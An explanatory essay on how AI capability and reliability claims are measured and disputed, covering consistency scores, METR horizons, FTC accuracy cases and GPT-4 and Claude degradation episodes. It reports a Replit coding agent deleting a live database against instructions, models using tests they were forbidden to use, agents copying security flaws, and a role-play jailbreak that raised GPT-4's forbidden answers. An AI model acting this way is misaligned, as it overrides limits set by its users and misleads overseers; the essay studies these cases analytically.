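An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets a consistency score of 0.36. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, but so does one that fails every time, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but that is no reason to buy a smaller model if it consistently fails.

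The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while this score rose only slightly. Its gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended.

Part of this slow growth comes from how the reliability score is built. Most models already scored close to the maximum on handling tool failures and changed formats, so those two measures had little room to rise. A point of reliability is also not equivalent to a point of accuracy, because the two use different scales. The individual measures are better evidence. Consistency of outcomes had plenty of room to improve, but even the newest models did not reliably do better on it across both benchmarks.

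The study also tested models on only 26 tasks, with one harness for each benchmark, and several stronger models have come out since. It set the temperature to zero where possible, so a product that runs at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current models are well short of that on realistic tasks. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use.

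How much reliability a buyer needs depends partly on whether someone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It could be useful to a programmer who reviews its code but unacceptable as a customer-service agent that issues refunds on its own.

None of these scores is a typical-input score for a particular product, because GPT-4o wrote the reworded instructions and the tasks came from benchmarks. A buyer can still use the same method by running a sample of its own requests several times each and adding the variations its staff and customers are likely to introduce.

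### A higher threshold for the same model

Requiring a higher success rate can make the same model look much less capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

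METR puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives its 80% horizon as just over three hours. A user who needs 80% success instead of 50% is therefore limited to tasks less than a fifth as long.

METR gets both numbers from one curve. For each model, it fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results on more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. If the curve depends on the logarithm of task length, it has the form

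P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours, b is about 0.83. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be under four minutes.

That last figure is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The figure still illustrates why a 16-hour horizon should not reassure a buyer who can tolerate only one failure in 100.

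The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In an earlier note, METR (2026) estimated the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models.

A higher threshold makes the claim stricter, but the inputs are still not typical. Before the main test, METR tries harnesses on a small set of tasks, picks a suitable one and fixes spurious failures. The tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. An 80% horizon therefore doesn't predict what will happen when an office worker types a vague request.

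Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks. A buyer who wants an agent to click through an old booking system should not rely on a horizon measured on programming tasks.

Even at one task length, a 50% success rate can be an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer whose work resembles the first third would get much better results than the average.

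### What the law requires of accuracy claims

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, brought a case against Workado, the seller of a tool for detecting AI-generated text. Workado had advertised that the tool was more than 98% accurate on all types of text. A central issue was the difference between accuracy on suitable inputs and accuracy on customers' inputs.

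The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleged that Workado lacked reliable evidence for its claim of 98% accuracy. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing content. The model correctly classified only about 53% of AI-generated text that wasn't academic.

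Even if the tool did classify 98% of academic AI-generated text correctly, it would get only 57.5% right for a customer with one academic text in ten. The 98% figure would badly mislead this customer because most of their texts aren't academic.

An FTC official announcing the case described the product as "no better than a coin toss". The 53% figure alone does not establish that, because it covers only AI-written text. If the tool almost never flagged human writing by mistake, it would be considerably better than a coin toss, though still far worse than advertised.

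Under the final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of its detection products only if the claims are not misleading and it has reliable evidence for them. It must also keep that evidence and write to its customers about the settlement. CyberScoop reported that Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, so the case shows what the FTC considers deceptive rather than what a court has decided.

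The Workado order generally lasts 20 years, but after the FTC proposed it, the Trump administration told the agency to review past orders and try to change any that unduly burden innovation. This instruction was part of the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. That case concerned what users might do with a product, not a false claim about how well it worked. In January 2026, the FTC case page still listed the Workado order as approved.

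The law firm Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do, but is cutting back enforcement over their actual capabilities. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. Holland & Knight says that under the proposal, wrong answers aren't unlawful in themselves, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely they are. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported that the public comment period had closed on 31 July and that the FTC had not yet adopted the policy.

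Older FTC guidance on testimonials comes even closer to the typical-input definition. The 2009 revision, which LegalFix reproduces, states that if an advertisement shows a customer's results on a key feature of a product, people will probably assume that other customers generally get similar results "in actual, albeit variable, conditions of use". The advertiser needs evidence that they do. Otherwise, it should clearly disclose the performance customers can generally expect.

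The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, revised again in 2023, still include an example in which an advertiser must disclose typical results because a customer's cholesterol fell much more than most people's. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law and are not themselves binding, but ignoring them can lead to enforcement.

The same reasoning would apply to an advertisement in which an experienced prompt writer says a chatbot drafted a perfect contract. The seller would need evidence that customers generally get contracts that good, or would have to disclose what they generally get. This part of the guidance would not cover a company's own benchmark score, because a score is not a testimonial, but the general ban on deceptive claims would.

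The European Union's AI Act sets more specific duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, though these duties do not apply yet. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 13 requires them to also describe the intended purpose, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The intended purpose covers the conditions of use that the provider specifies, including in its sales material.

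A provider could still report a high accuracy by defining the intended purpose narrowly. But a buyer could then see that the figure covers, for example, only typed applications in English, and ask for separate results on the kinds of applications it receives.

### Publishing only the best score

Sellers can also make a product look better by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people write their own prompts, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the leaderboard let a small group of companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. The paper names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries in the period it studied.

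In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The researchers also entered several versions of their own models on the real leaderboard and found that this could improve a company's ranking even if the versions were identical.

If the versions are identical, the gain comes from luck alone, as it does when picking the best of 50 equally good prompts. If they differ, a company can reasonably argue that private testing helps it find and release the version people like best. The winning version's score will still tend to be too high unless the leaderboard bases it on new votes.

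Chatbot Arena is closer to ordinary use than most benchmarks because visitors write the prompts, but a seller can still inflate a model's score by withholding disappointing results. Even an unbiased score would measure only which replies visitors preferred, not whether the replies were correct or how the model would do on a particular company's work.

Buyers can also be shown best-case scores without anyone hiding a result. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that used OpenAI's own context features, so a buyer who runs the model without them should not expect a similar score.

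### What typical cases miss

An average over ordinary inputs can hide rare failures that do enormous damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A product that did this once in 10,000 tasks could still have a success rate as high as 99.99%, which would look excellent despite the harm to the user who lost the database.

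For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score. Their separate safety score is

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

Severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. But this score is also an average, so an agent that commits minor violations on 10% of tasks and one that commits serious violations on 2.5% both score 0.975. Most buyers would want to know which agent they were getting, so the seller should report serious violations separately.

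Rare failures also take a lot of testing to find. To be 95% confident that a serious failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company would need to run about 30,000 representative tasks without one. Few buyers can run that many before they sign a contract. It is often more practical to prevent some failures, for example by not giving the agent permission to delete databases, and to search deliberately for inputs that cause others.

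Another objection is that users improve. A typical-input score from a product's first month may be too low once staff have learned how to word their requests, and a buyer who rejects the product because of it could miss a good investment. A best-case score is useful here because it shows how much the buyer might gain from training staff or from a template that rewrites requests automatically. But the buyer should count that gain only after a trial with its own staff, because in the UK medical-advice study, models did very well alone, yet people who used them did no better than the control group.

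A product's users may also include attackers. A customer-service agent deals mostly with honest people, but some customers will try to talk it into refunds they aren't owed. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents in τ-bench conversations gave in to emotional appeals or false claims of authority, but did not test deliberate attacks.

Suppose one customer in 10,000 uses a trick that always gets an undeserved $500 refund from a company's agent. The trick costs an average of five cents per conversation, which the company might accept. If the customer posts the trick online and one in 100 people starts using it, the average cost rises to $5. The company couldn't have predicted this increase from last month's conversations, because customers changed what they typed after learning the trick. A company that lets an agent pay refunds therefore needs to test it on ordinary requests to estimate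 everyday costs, and have skilled people try to cheat it before customers do.

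## How can one failure get two correct verdicts?

People can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it can do the task, as they might about the invented model that scored 95% with an expert template and 38% on its users' own wordings. Real disputes are messier because the parties rarely say what their claim covers, and errors in the test get mixed up with the disagreement. An early example was the 2023 argument over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse.

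### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had gotten worse since its release in March. That July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of the model in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* When they asked whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, a result reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

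Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the right answer was always yes, so a model could get full marks without doing any arithmetic. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed.

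Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. On the combined test, the March version of GPT-4 scored 84.0% and the June version scored 51.1%, barely better than the 50% a model would get by always answering "composite". The March version can't have answered "prime" every time. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to average 84%.

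The two sets of composites explain why the results look so different. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and about 95% have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor that small. A model that looks for small factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on the first set and terribly on the second. The March version probably worked roughly like this, though it made mistakes even on easy numbers, once stating that 4,323 (3 × 1,441) isn't divisible by 3. "Guessing" doesn't quite describe what it did, but it had no general ability to test for primes that the June version could have lost.

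### Missing steps

The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version's replies averaged 638 characters and the June version's about four, enough for "[No]". Asking for steps raised the March version's accuracy on primes from 59.6% to 84.0% but made no difference to the June version, which answered without showing any steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the June version skip the steps but doubted that it mattered. In one March reply, the model listed every factor it needed to check, then gave an answer without dividing by any of them.

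The steps clearly mattered on another task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1. The March version's accuracy was 27.0% without steps and 83.6% with them. The June version scored 35.2% under the prompt that asked for steps.

It is therefore correct that GPT-4 got much worse at counting happy numbers when people used this prompt. But finding out whether it could still count them would require a prompt that got the June version to write out the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the ability had probably survived, because models acquire their capabilities in the first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat, and later fine-tuning mainly changes behaviour. That makes a loss less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their verdict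 that there was "no evidence of capability degradation" is sound, but it doesn't establish that every ability was intact.

In slides for a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) went further and wrote that eliciting the capability needed slightly different prompts. This can't be quite right for primes, since they had argued that no version had the capability.

### Code that stopped running

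For code, the evidence that the ability survived is much stronger. Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems to GPT-4, asked for "the code only", and sent each reply straight to a website that runs and tests code. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10% with the June version, which had started to put formatting marks around its code. Those marks make a chat window display the code neatly, but they stopped it from running on the website.

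Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this penalized the newer model for trying to be helpful. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%. With only 50 problems, the rise from 26 passes to 35 could be partly luck, but there is no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

Formatting could also make an update look like an improvement. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside a program that looks up answers on Wikipedia and requires replies in a fixed format. The score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the program couldn't parse the reply. A reader who attributes the fall in the code score to formatting should be just as cautious about treating this rise as a new ability.

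None of this helped a developer whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly. On figures like these, the software would have gone from working about half the time to a tenth of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such users had a real problem, because finding prompts that work takes a lot of effort, and an update can undo that work. OpenAI let developers keep using an older version, but only for a few months.

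The programmer Simon Willison (2023) held both views. He doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He also asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation. That complaint would be justified even if every update had made GPT-4 more capable.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

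In the GPT-4 dispute, OpenAI had changed the model, but a product's answers can also get worse while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded some of Claude's replies in August and early September 2025.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can affect that many people because each of them sends many messages. At a constant 0.8%, with every message routed independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at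 least one being misrouted. But the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so the bug affected some people much more than others.

The other two bugs affected how the software chose each token. One was a faulty setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. In the car-wash example, this would be like deleting "drive" from the list after the model had scored it highest.

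Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the faulty changes and replaced the shortcut with an exact method, all without retraining anything. Users who said that Claude had got worse were right about the product. Someone who said that Sonnet 4 was as capable as ever would also have been right under Harding and Sharadin's definition, which treats the choice of tokens as a condition, not as part of the model. This explanation of the failure is Anthropic's own, but foreign characters in English text are hard to explain as a loss of ability and fit a software fault well.

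Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints were therefore important evidence, even though most users couldn't have known whether the model or the systems around it were at fault.

### The same models in two products

A similar wave of complaints came in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced it to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected, so this time there was a useful comparison.

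In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make replies faster. Later that month, it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. In April, it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words, which lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation. It had undone all three changes by 20 April.

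Outsiders had noticed as well. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in her analysis. InfoQ also explains that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the ones customers had, so their experience was a poor guide to what customers were getting.

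The lower effort setting is the clearest case of two correct verdicts. Any user could have changed it back, so Claude Code could still work at high effort, but people who left the setting alone got worse results.

### A perfect content filter

In these cases somebody wanted the missing ability back, but Harding and Sharadin describe a case where the developer wants the product to fail. They imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind before the user sees it, whatever the prompt. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but that the model and filter together lack it. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which someone may be able to break in general but not while it is wrapped.

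The verdict on the product matters to a company deciding whether to offer it to the public. If the company gives some customers unfiltered access, the verdict on the model matters too. It also matters to whoever guards the weights, because a thief who copied them wouldn't copy the filter.

Real safeguards are not perfect, so the verdict on the product can also depend on the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 questions that it was not supposed to answer directly. The June version answered 5% of them, but 31% when the researchers added a popular prompt that told it to play an amoral, unfiltered chatbot. The product could give forbidden answers, although it rarely did when people asked plainly.

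### Is the dispute about words or facts?

Two people who disagree about what a model can do should each answer these questions:

- Is the claim about the weights, the weights in a particular harness, a product, or a person using the product?
- Who chooses the inputs?
- How much effort may they spend on finding conditions that work?
- What success rate is high enough?
- Is it worse to credit the model with an ability it lacks, or to overlook one it has?

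Carro and colleagues want evaluators to supply much of this information. Their framework includes the exact version of the system, its settings and tools, the computing budget, and where the inputs came from.

Suppose a developer says that GPT-4 can no longer write working code, and a researcher says that it can. The developer means GPT-4 inside an existing program, with an existing prompt and no extra work. The researcher means the model itself, and is willing to tidy up its replies. Once they explain this, both can accept the 10% and the 70%, and they disagree only about which figure should determine whether GPT-4 "can" write working code.

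The harm each mistake would cause helps people decide which verdict to act on, but it doesn't affect whether either verdict is true. Someone choosing software for next week should use the 10% figure, unless they plan to change the program. Someone worried that the model could write malicious code should use the 70% figure, because a misuser can delete a few stray marks.

If the two people agree on all five answers and still expect different results, their dispute is factual, and they need another experiment.

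### What to repair, and who should do it

| Case | Best-case verdict | Verdict on what users got | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and code, June 2023 | No sign of a lost ability | Far fewer replies ran as written | Remove the extra text | The application's developer |
| GPT-4 and happy numbers, June 2023 | Unknown without a better prompt | Accuracy fell from 84% to 35% | New instructions or further training | Users or OpenAI |
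| Claude, August–September 2025 | The models were unchanged | Some replies were worse | Fix routing and token selection | Anthropic's infrastructure engineers |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | The models still worked well through the API | Some sessions were worse | Restore settings, fix the bug and remove an instruction | Anthropic's product team |
| Perfect content filter | The model can produce the harmful output | The product can't | Limit access to the weights and to unfiltered versions | Whoever controls access |

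A wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of work. Retraining Sonnet 4 would not have stopped its requests from going to the wrong servers, and prompting advice would not have helped users whose software was losing the most probable token. If the June version of GPT-4 had lost the ability to program, removing the marks around its code would not have restored it.

Sometimes more than one repair would work. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, and the share of replies that followed the instruction exactly fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the answer. A developer could fix that with a program that ignores capitals. The missing reasoning steps are harder, because no program can recover steps that the model never wrote. If users couldn't find wording that brought them back, OpenAI would have to train the model to follow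 the request. (Whether a model that ignores such a request is misaligned is a separate question.)

Being able to fix a problem doesn't always make someone responsible for fixing it. An application's developer could remove GPT-4's extra marks with a few lines of code, but OpenAI had changed the format and could have warned everyone at once in its release notes. A company that answers every complaint with "the model can do it if you prompt it properly" may be telling the truth and still leave thousands of customers to solve the same problem separately.

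Claude Code's effort setting is some evidence that changing a default works better than making the setting more visible. After users complained, Anthropic first added startup notices and an on-screen selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic then changed the default back, which fixed the problem without users having to learn about the setting.

### When nobody has found conditions that work

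The five questions don't settle every dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

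The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a new approach.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the study, warned in 2023 against concluding from a failed prompt that a model lacks a capability, and the same objection applies here. Before the experiments, two-thirds of the collaborators they surveyed said that limitations of the harness might explain a failed run. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context at each restart. Earlier trials with reasoning switched off had also gone worse, so the conditions made some difference.

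Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw many of the same failures. They had also asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the OpenClaw setup, but it had little success. Lack of money probably didn't cause the original failures, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. But GPT-5.6 Sol used up its budget in just over two days, which partly explains why its experiments were too small.

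The parties can agree that the claim is about a model in any general-purpose harness, that experts may choose the instructions, and that success means a paper good enough for a leading conference. They still disagree about whether these models can succeed in any such harness. Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, although scores this low suggest that neither paper came close. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disclose this and have released reviews and logs for others to check.

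One good paper from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol would show that the harness or instructions had held that model back. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more projects with better harnesses, using GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If only the newer models succeed, that won't settle what the older ones could have done.

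## Is it misalignment when the model could have done better?

When a model fails on one input and succeeds on another, its users may feel that it had the ability and held it back. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI based a test for misalignment on this idea, distinguishing misalignment from incompetence. The distinction affects what a developer should do, because more training may give an incompetent model the skill it lacks, but a misaligned model may use the extra skill for something other than what people want.

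### The Codex definition

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub. The paper informally calls a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it. Because it is unclear whether a language model chooses anything, an appendix gives conditions that an experimenter can check.

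They count a model as capable of a task X if it has the capacity for X, including a latent capacity that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Either of these is enough to establish it:

- Someone can get the model to do X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, by altering the network directly, or by another technique that draws on abilities the model already has.
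- The model is capable of some other task Y, and it has to do X in order to do Y.

Now suppose the model outputs B when the user would prefer A. It is intent misaligned if it is also

- capable of outputting A, and
- capable of telling when the user wants A from when the user wants B.

A model doesn't meet the conditions for misalignment if it misunderstands the user because it can't tell the situations apart. For example, a model that uses American spelling for a British user could have used British spelling, but it couldn't tell that the user wanted it if nothing in the conversation suggested where the user was from.

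The ability condition is a very generous best-case definition. It sets no success rate, and it permits fine-tuning, though Harding and Sharadin would say that a fine-tuned model is a different model. Chen, Tworek and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition has problems.

### Buggy code after buggy examples

The test of Codex used 30 short programming problems, each with a solution written to contain a subtle bug. For example, one function is supposed to list the planets between two given planets, but the buggy version works only if the first planet is nearer the Sun.

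They then gave Codex 158 problems to solve. Before each problem, the prompt contained three worked examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also contained a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. Automatic tests checked Codex's solutions.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but didn't eliminate the difference. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than it could have. The paper plots the bug rates as curves without giving exact figures.

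The gap also grew with model size, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues expected it to persist or get worse with more data and training. The gap can grow even as models get better at writing code. Suppose a small model solves 10% of problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a larger model solves 40% and 28%. The larger model does better in both cases, but its gap is 12 points rather than 2. A model that solves few problems even after correct examples can't have a large gap.

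The argument for calling Codex misaligned is that it wrote extra bugs even though it was capable of writing fewer and of telling what the user wanted. The experiment supports the first claim about its abilities, because Codex wrote fewer bugs after good examples. The second claim rests on the researchers' assumption that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code, and they did not run that fine-tuning.

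They noted that a robustness failure could also explain the result. Perhaps the buggy examples were so unfamiliar that Codex could no longer write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains a lot of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug, such as counting one step too far or mistyping a single character. Code with such bugs often runs without an error message but gives the wrong answer.

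That argument is good for each bug but weaker for the whole prompt. Three flawed textbook solutions in a row, followed by a request for correct code, may be rare even on GitHub. The researchers could have tested for this with examples that were correct but equally unusual. If Codex had still written worse code, unfamiliarity would have been part of the explanation.

Their explanation is that Codex was "trying" (in roughly the sense Harding and Sharadin later used) to continue the text rather than help the user. Its training rewarded it for predicting what comes next in a file, and in real files bad code often follows bad code. They predicted that models trained this way would also follow insecure code with more insecure code.

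### Do current models still do this?

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that current models copy security flaws. They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a dangerous memory error. They deleted the code at each place and asked an agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and contained the same kind of flaw in the other. The request was the same in both versions and did not mention security.

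GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42% when it was insecure. The other four agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3. All five did worse when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average.

The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need the existing code. In 96 further tasks, three of the agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to other, unrelated applications. Compared with having no neighbouring code, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The 35-point gap isn't an estimate for programming in general, because it comes from places the researchers picked because an agent would find similar code there to imitate.

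As with Codex, instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Sun and colleagues told agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. In the C and C++ projects, this narrowed the gap, but every agent still did worse near insecure code. In the web applications, the warning helped Claude Opus 5 do as well as it had without neighbouring code, but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring code when given this warning than when told to follow the existing style, so they seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of picking out the bad parts.

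The study also has some evidence on whether agents can recognize their flaws, which the Codex experiment lacked. When the researchers asked agents to review the flawed code they had written in the C and C++ projects, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain their choices, they attributed the flawed choice to following other code in 76.5% of cases. This looks like misalignment by the letter of the 2021 definition, but a request to look for bugs is a strong hint, so an agent that finds a flaw during a review may not have noticed it while writing. A model's explanation of its own output also may not describe what caused it.

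Errors earlier in a conversation can have a similar effect outside programming. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up one number per turn and keep a running total. They planted mistakes in the models' earlier answers, and the more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reason before answering were unaffected.

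The coding agents also ran with reasoning switched on, but they still copied flaws. One likely reason is that programmers usually want new code to resemble existing code, whereas a model has nothing to learn from a wrong total.

### Barnes's proposal to measure it

Elizabeth Barnes, who co-wrote the Codex paper, proposed in 2021 to turn the idea into a regular measurement. She called a model "obviously misaligned" on a task if it showed any of several signs. One was answering a question wrongly when the model could be shown to "know" the right answer in another context. Another was improving significantly after a change to the prompt that gave no further information about the task, and so wouldn't help a person do it. A third was improving when the temperature was adjusted.

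People would then rate a model's outputs using a description of good behaviour and a list of what the model could do, which researchers would draw up beforehand. Barnes's list for the largest models of 2021 included near-perfect English spelling and the ability to reply "I don't know". She thought those models probably couldn't do mental arithmetic with more than a few digits. Raters would mark many outputs as ambiguous at first, but she hoped better instructions would reduce their number until a developer could guarantee, say, that fewer than 2% of outputs were obviously misaligned.

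She suggested taking the prompts from records of real use, partly because developers could train a model to do well on a fixed list. Her measure would then use both definitions, the best case to establish what the model can do and typical inputs to establish what it does. A rough version is

shortfall = best-case score − typical-input score

For the invented model with three wordings, the gap is 95% − 38%, or 57 points. All of it would count as misalignment, provided the expert template contains no information about the task that the plain wording left out.

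Barnes also suggested testing recognition more directly. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on a small set of outputs labelled by whether they met the user's intent, then count how often the model produced something it would classify as a failure.

Under this proposal, poor elicitation makes a model look better aligned. If researchers leave an ability off the list, raters will excuse failures that the model could have avoided. Researchers also have to redo the list for every new model.

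Barnes's measure would track whether developers were improving their methods for making models behave as intended, and whether they used those methods in their products. She wrote that a good score would be neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding dangerous AI, and that the measure would not track harm and probably wouldn't require progress on detecting deception.

### What if the user wants several things?

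One reader of the proposal objected that people rarely want only one thing from an output. A programmer prefers working code to buggy code, all else equal, but may also want code that is short, clear and easy to change. A model that writes buggy code might have done better on these other qualities. To show misalignment, an evaluator would have to show that the model could have done better overall and that it could tell how the user would weigh the different qualities against each other.

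Barnes agreed that the definition contains a hidden "all else being equal", but didn't expect this to change many conclusions about the models of the time. She replied that A would ideally be the best answer according to the user, and B every worse answer. She used narrower categories such as "working" and "buggy" because they are easier to study. She also preferred to apply the definition to categories of output instead of single examples. Even a model that guesses what users want will sometimes guess right, and an evaluator could pick out those cases.

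The objection does little to weaken the Codex experiment, as the reader who raised it accepted, because a subtle bug doesn't benefit the user. It matters more for coding agents. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing structure and style, the effect of insecure neighbouring code on GLM 5.3 rose from 4.5 points to 9. An agent that copies a flaw under that instruction is at least partly doing what the user asked, although few programmers would consider a missing safety check a matter of style.

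Sometimes a model satisfies one wish by ignoring another. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) tested five fairly small models on 148 hard programming tasks. With only the task description, the models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks at the first attempt. With the tests for the code in the prompt, they solved 37.2% to 54.7%, including when the prompt forbade them to use the tests. Using the forbidden tests produced more working code but disobeyed the prompt. Whether the models could have done better therefore depends on whether the user cares more about working code or about obedience.

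### Could it have done better on that input?

Under the Codex definition, a model is misaligned only if it is capable of outputting A "instead", but the evidence of that ability can come from a different prompt. The fact that Codex wrote better code when its prompt contained good examples doesn't prove it could have done so when the examples were bad.

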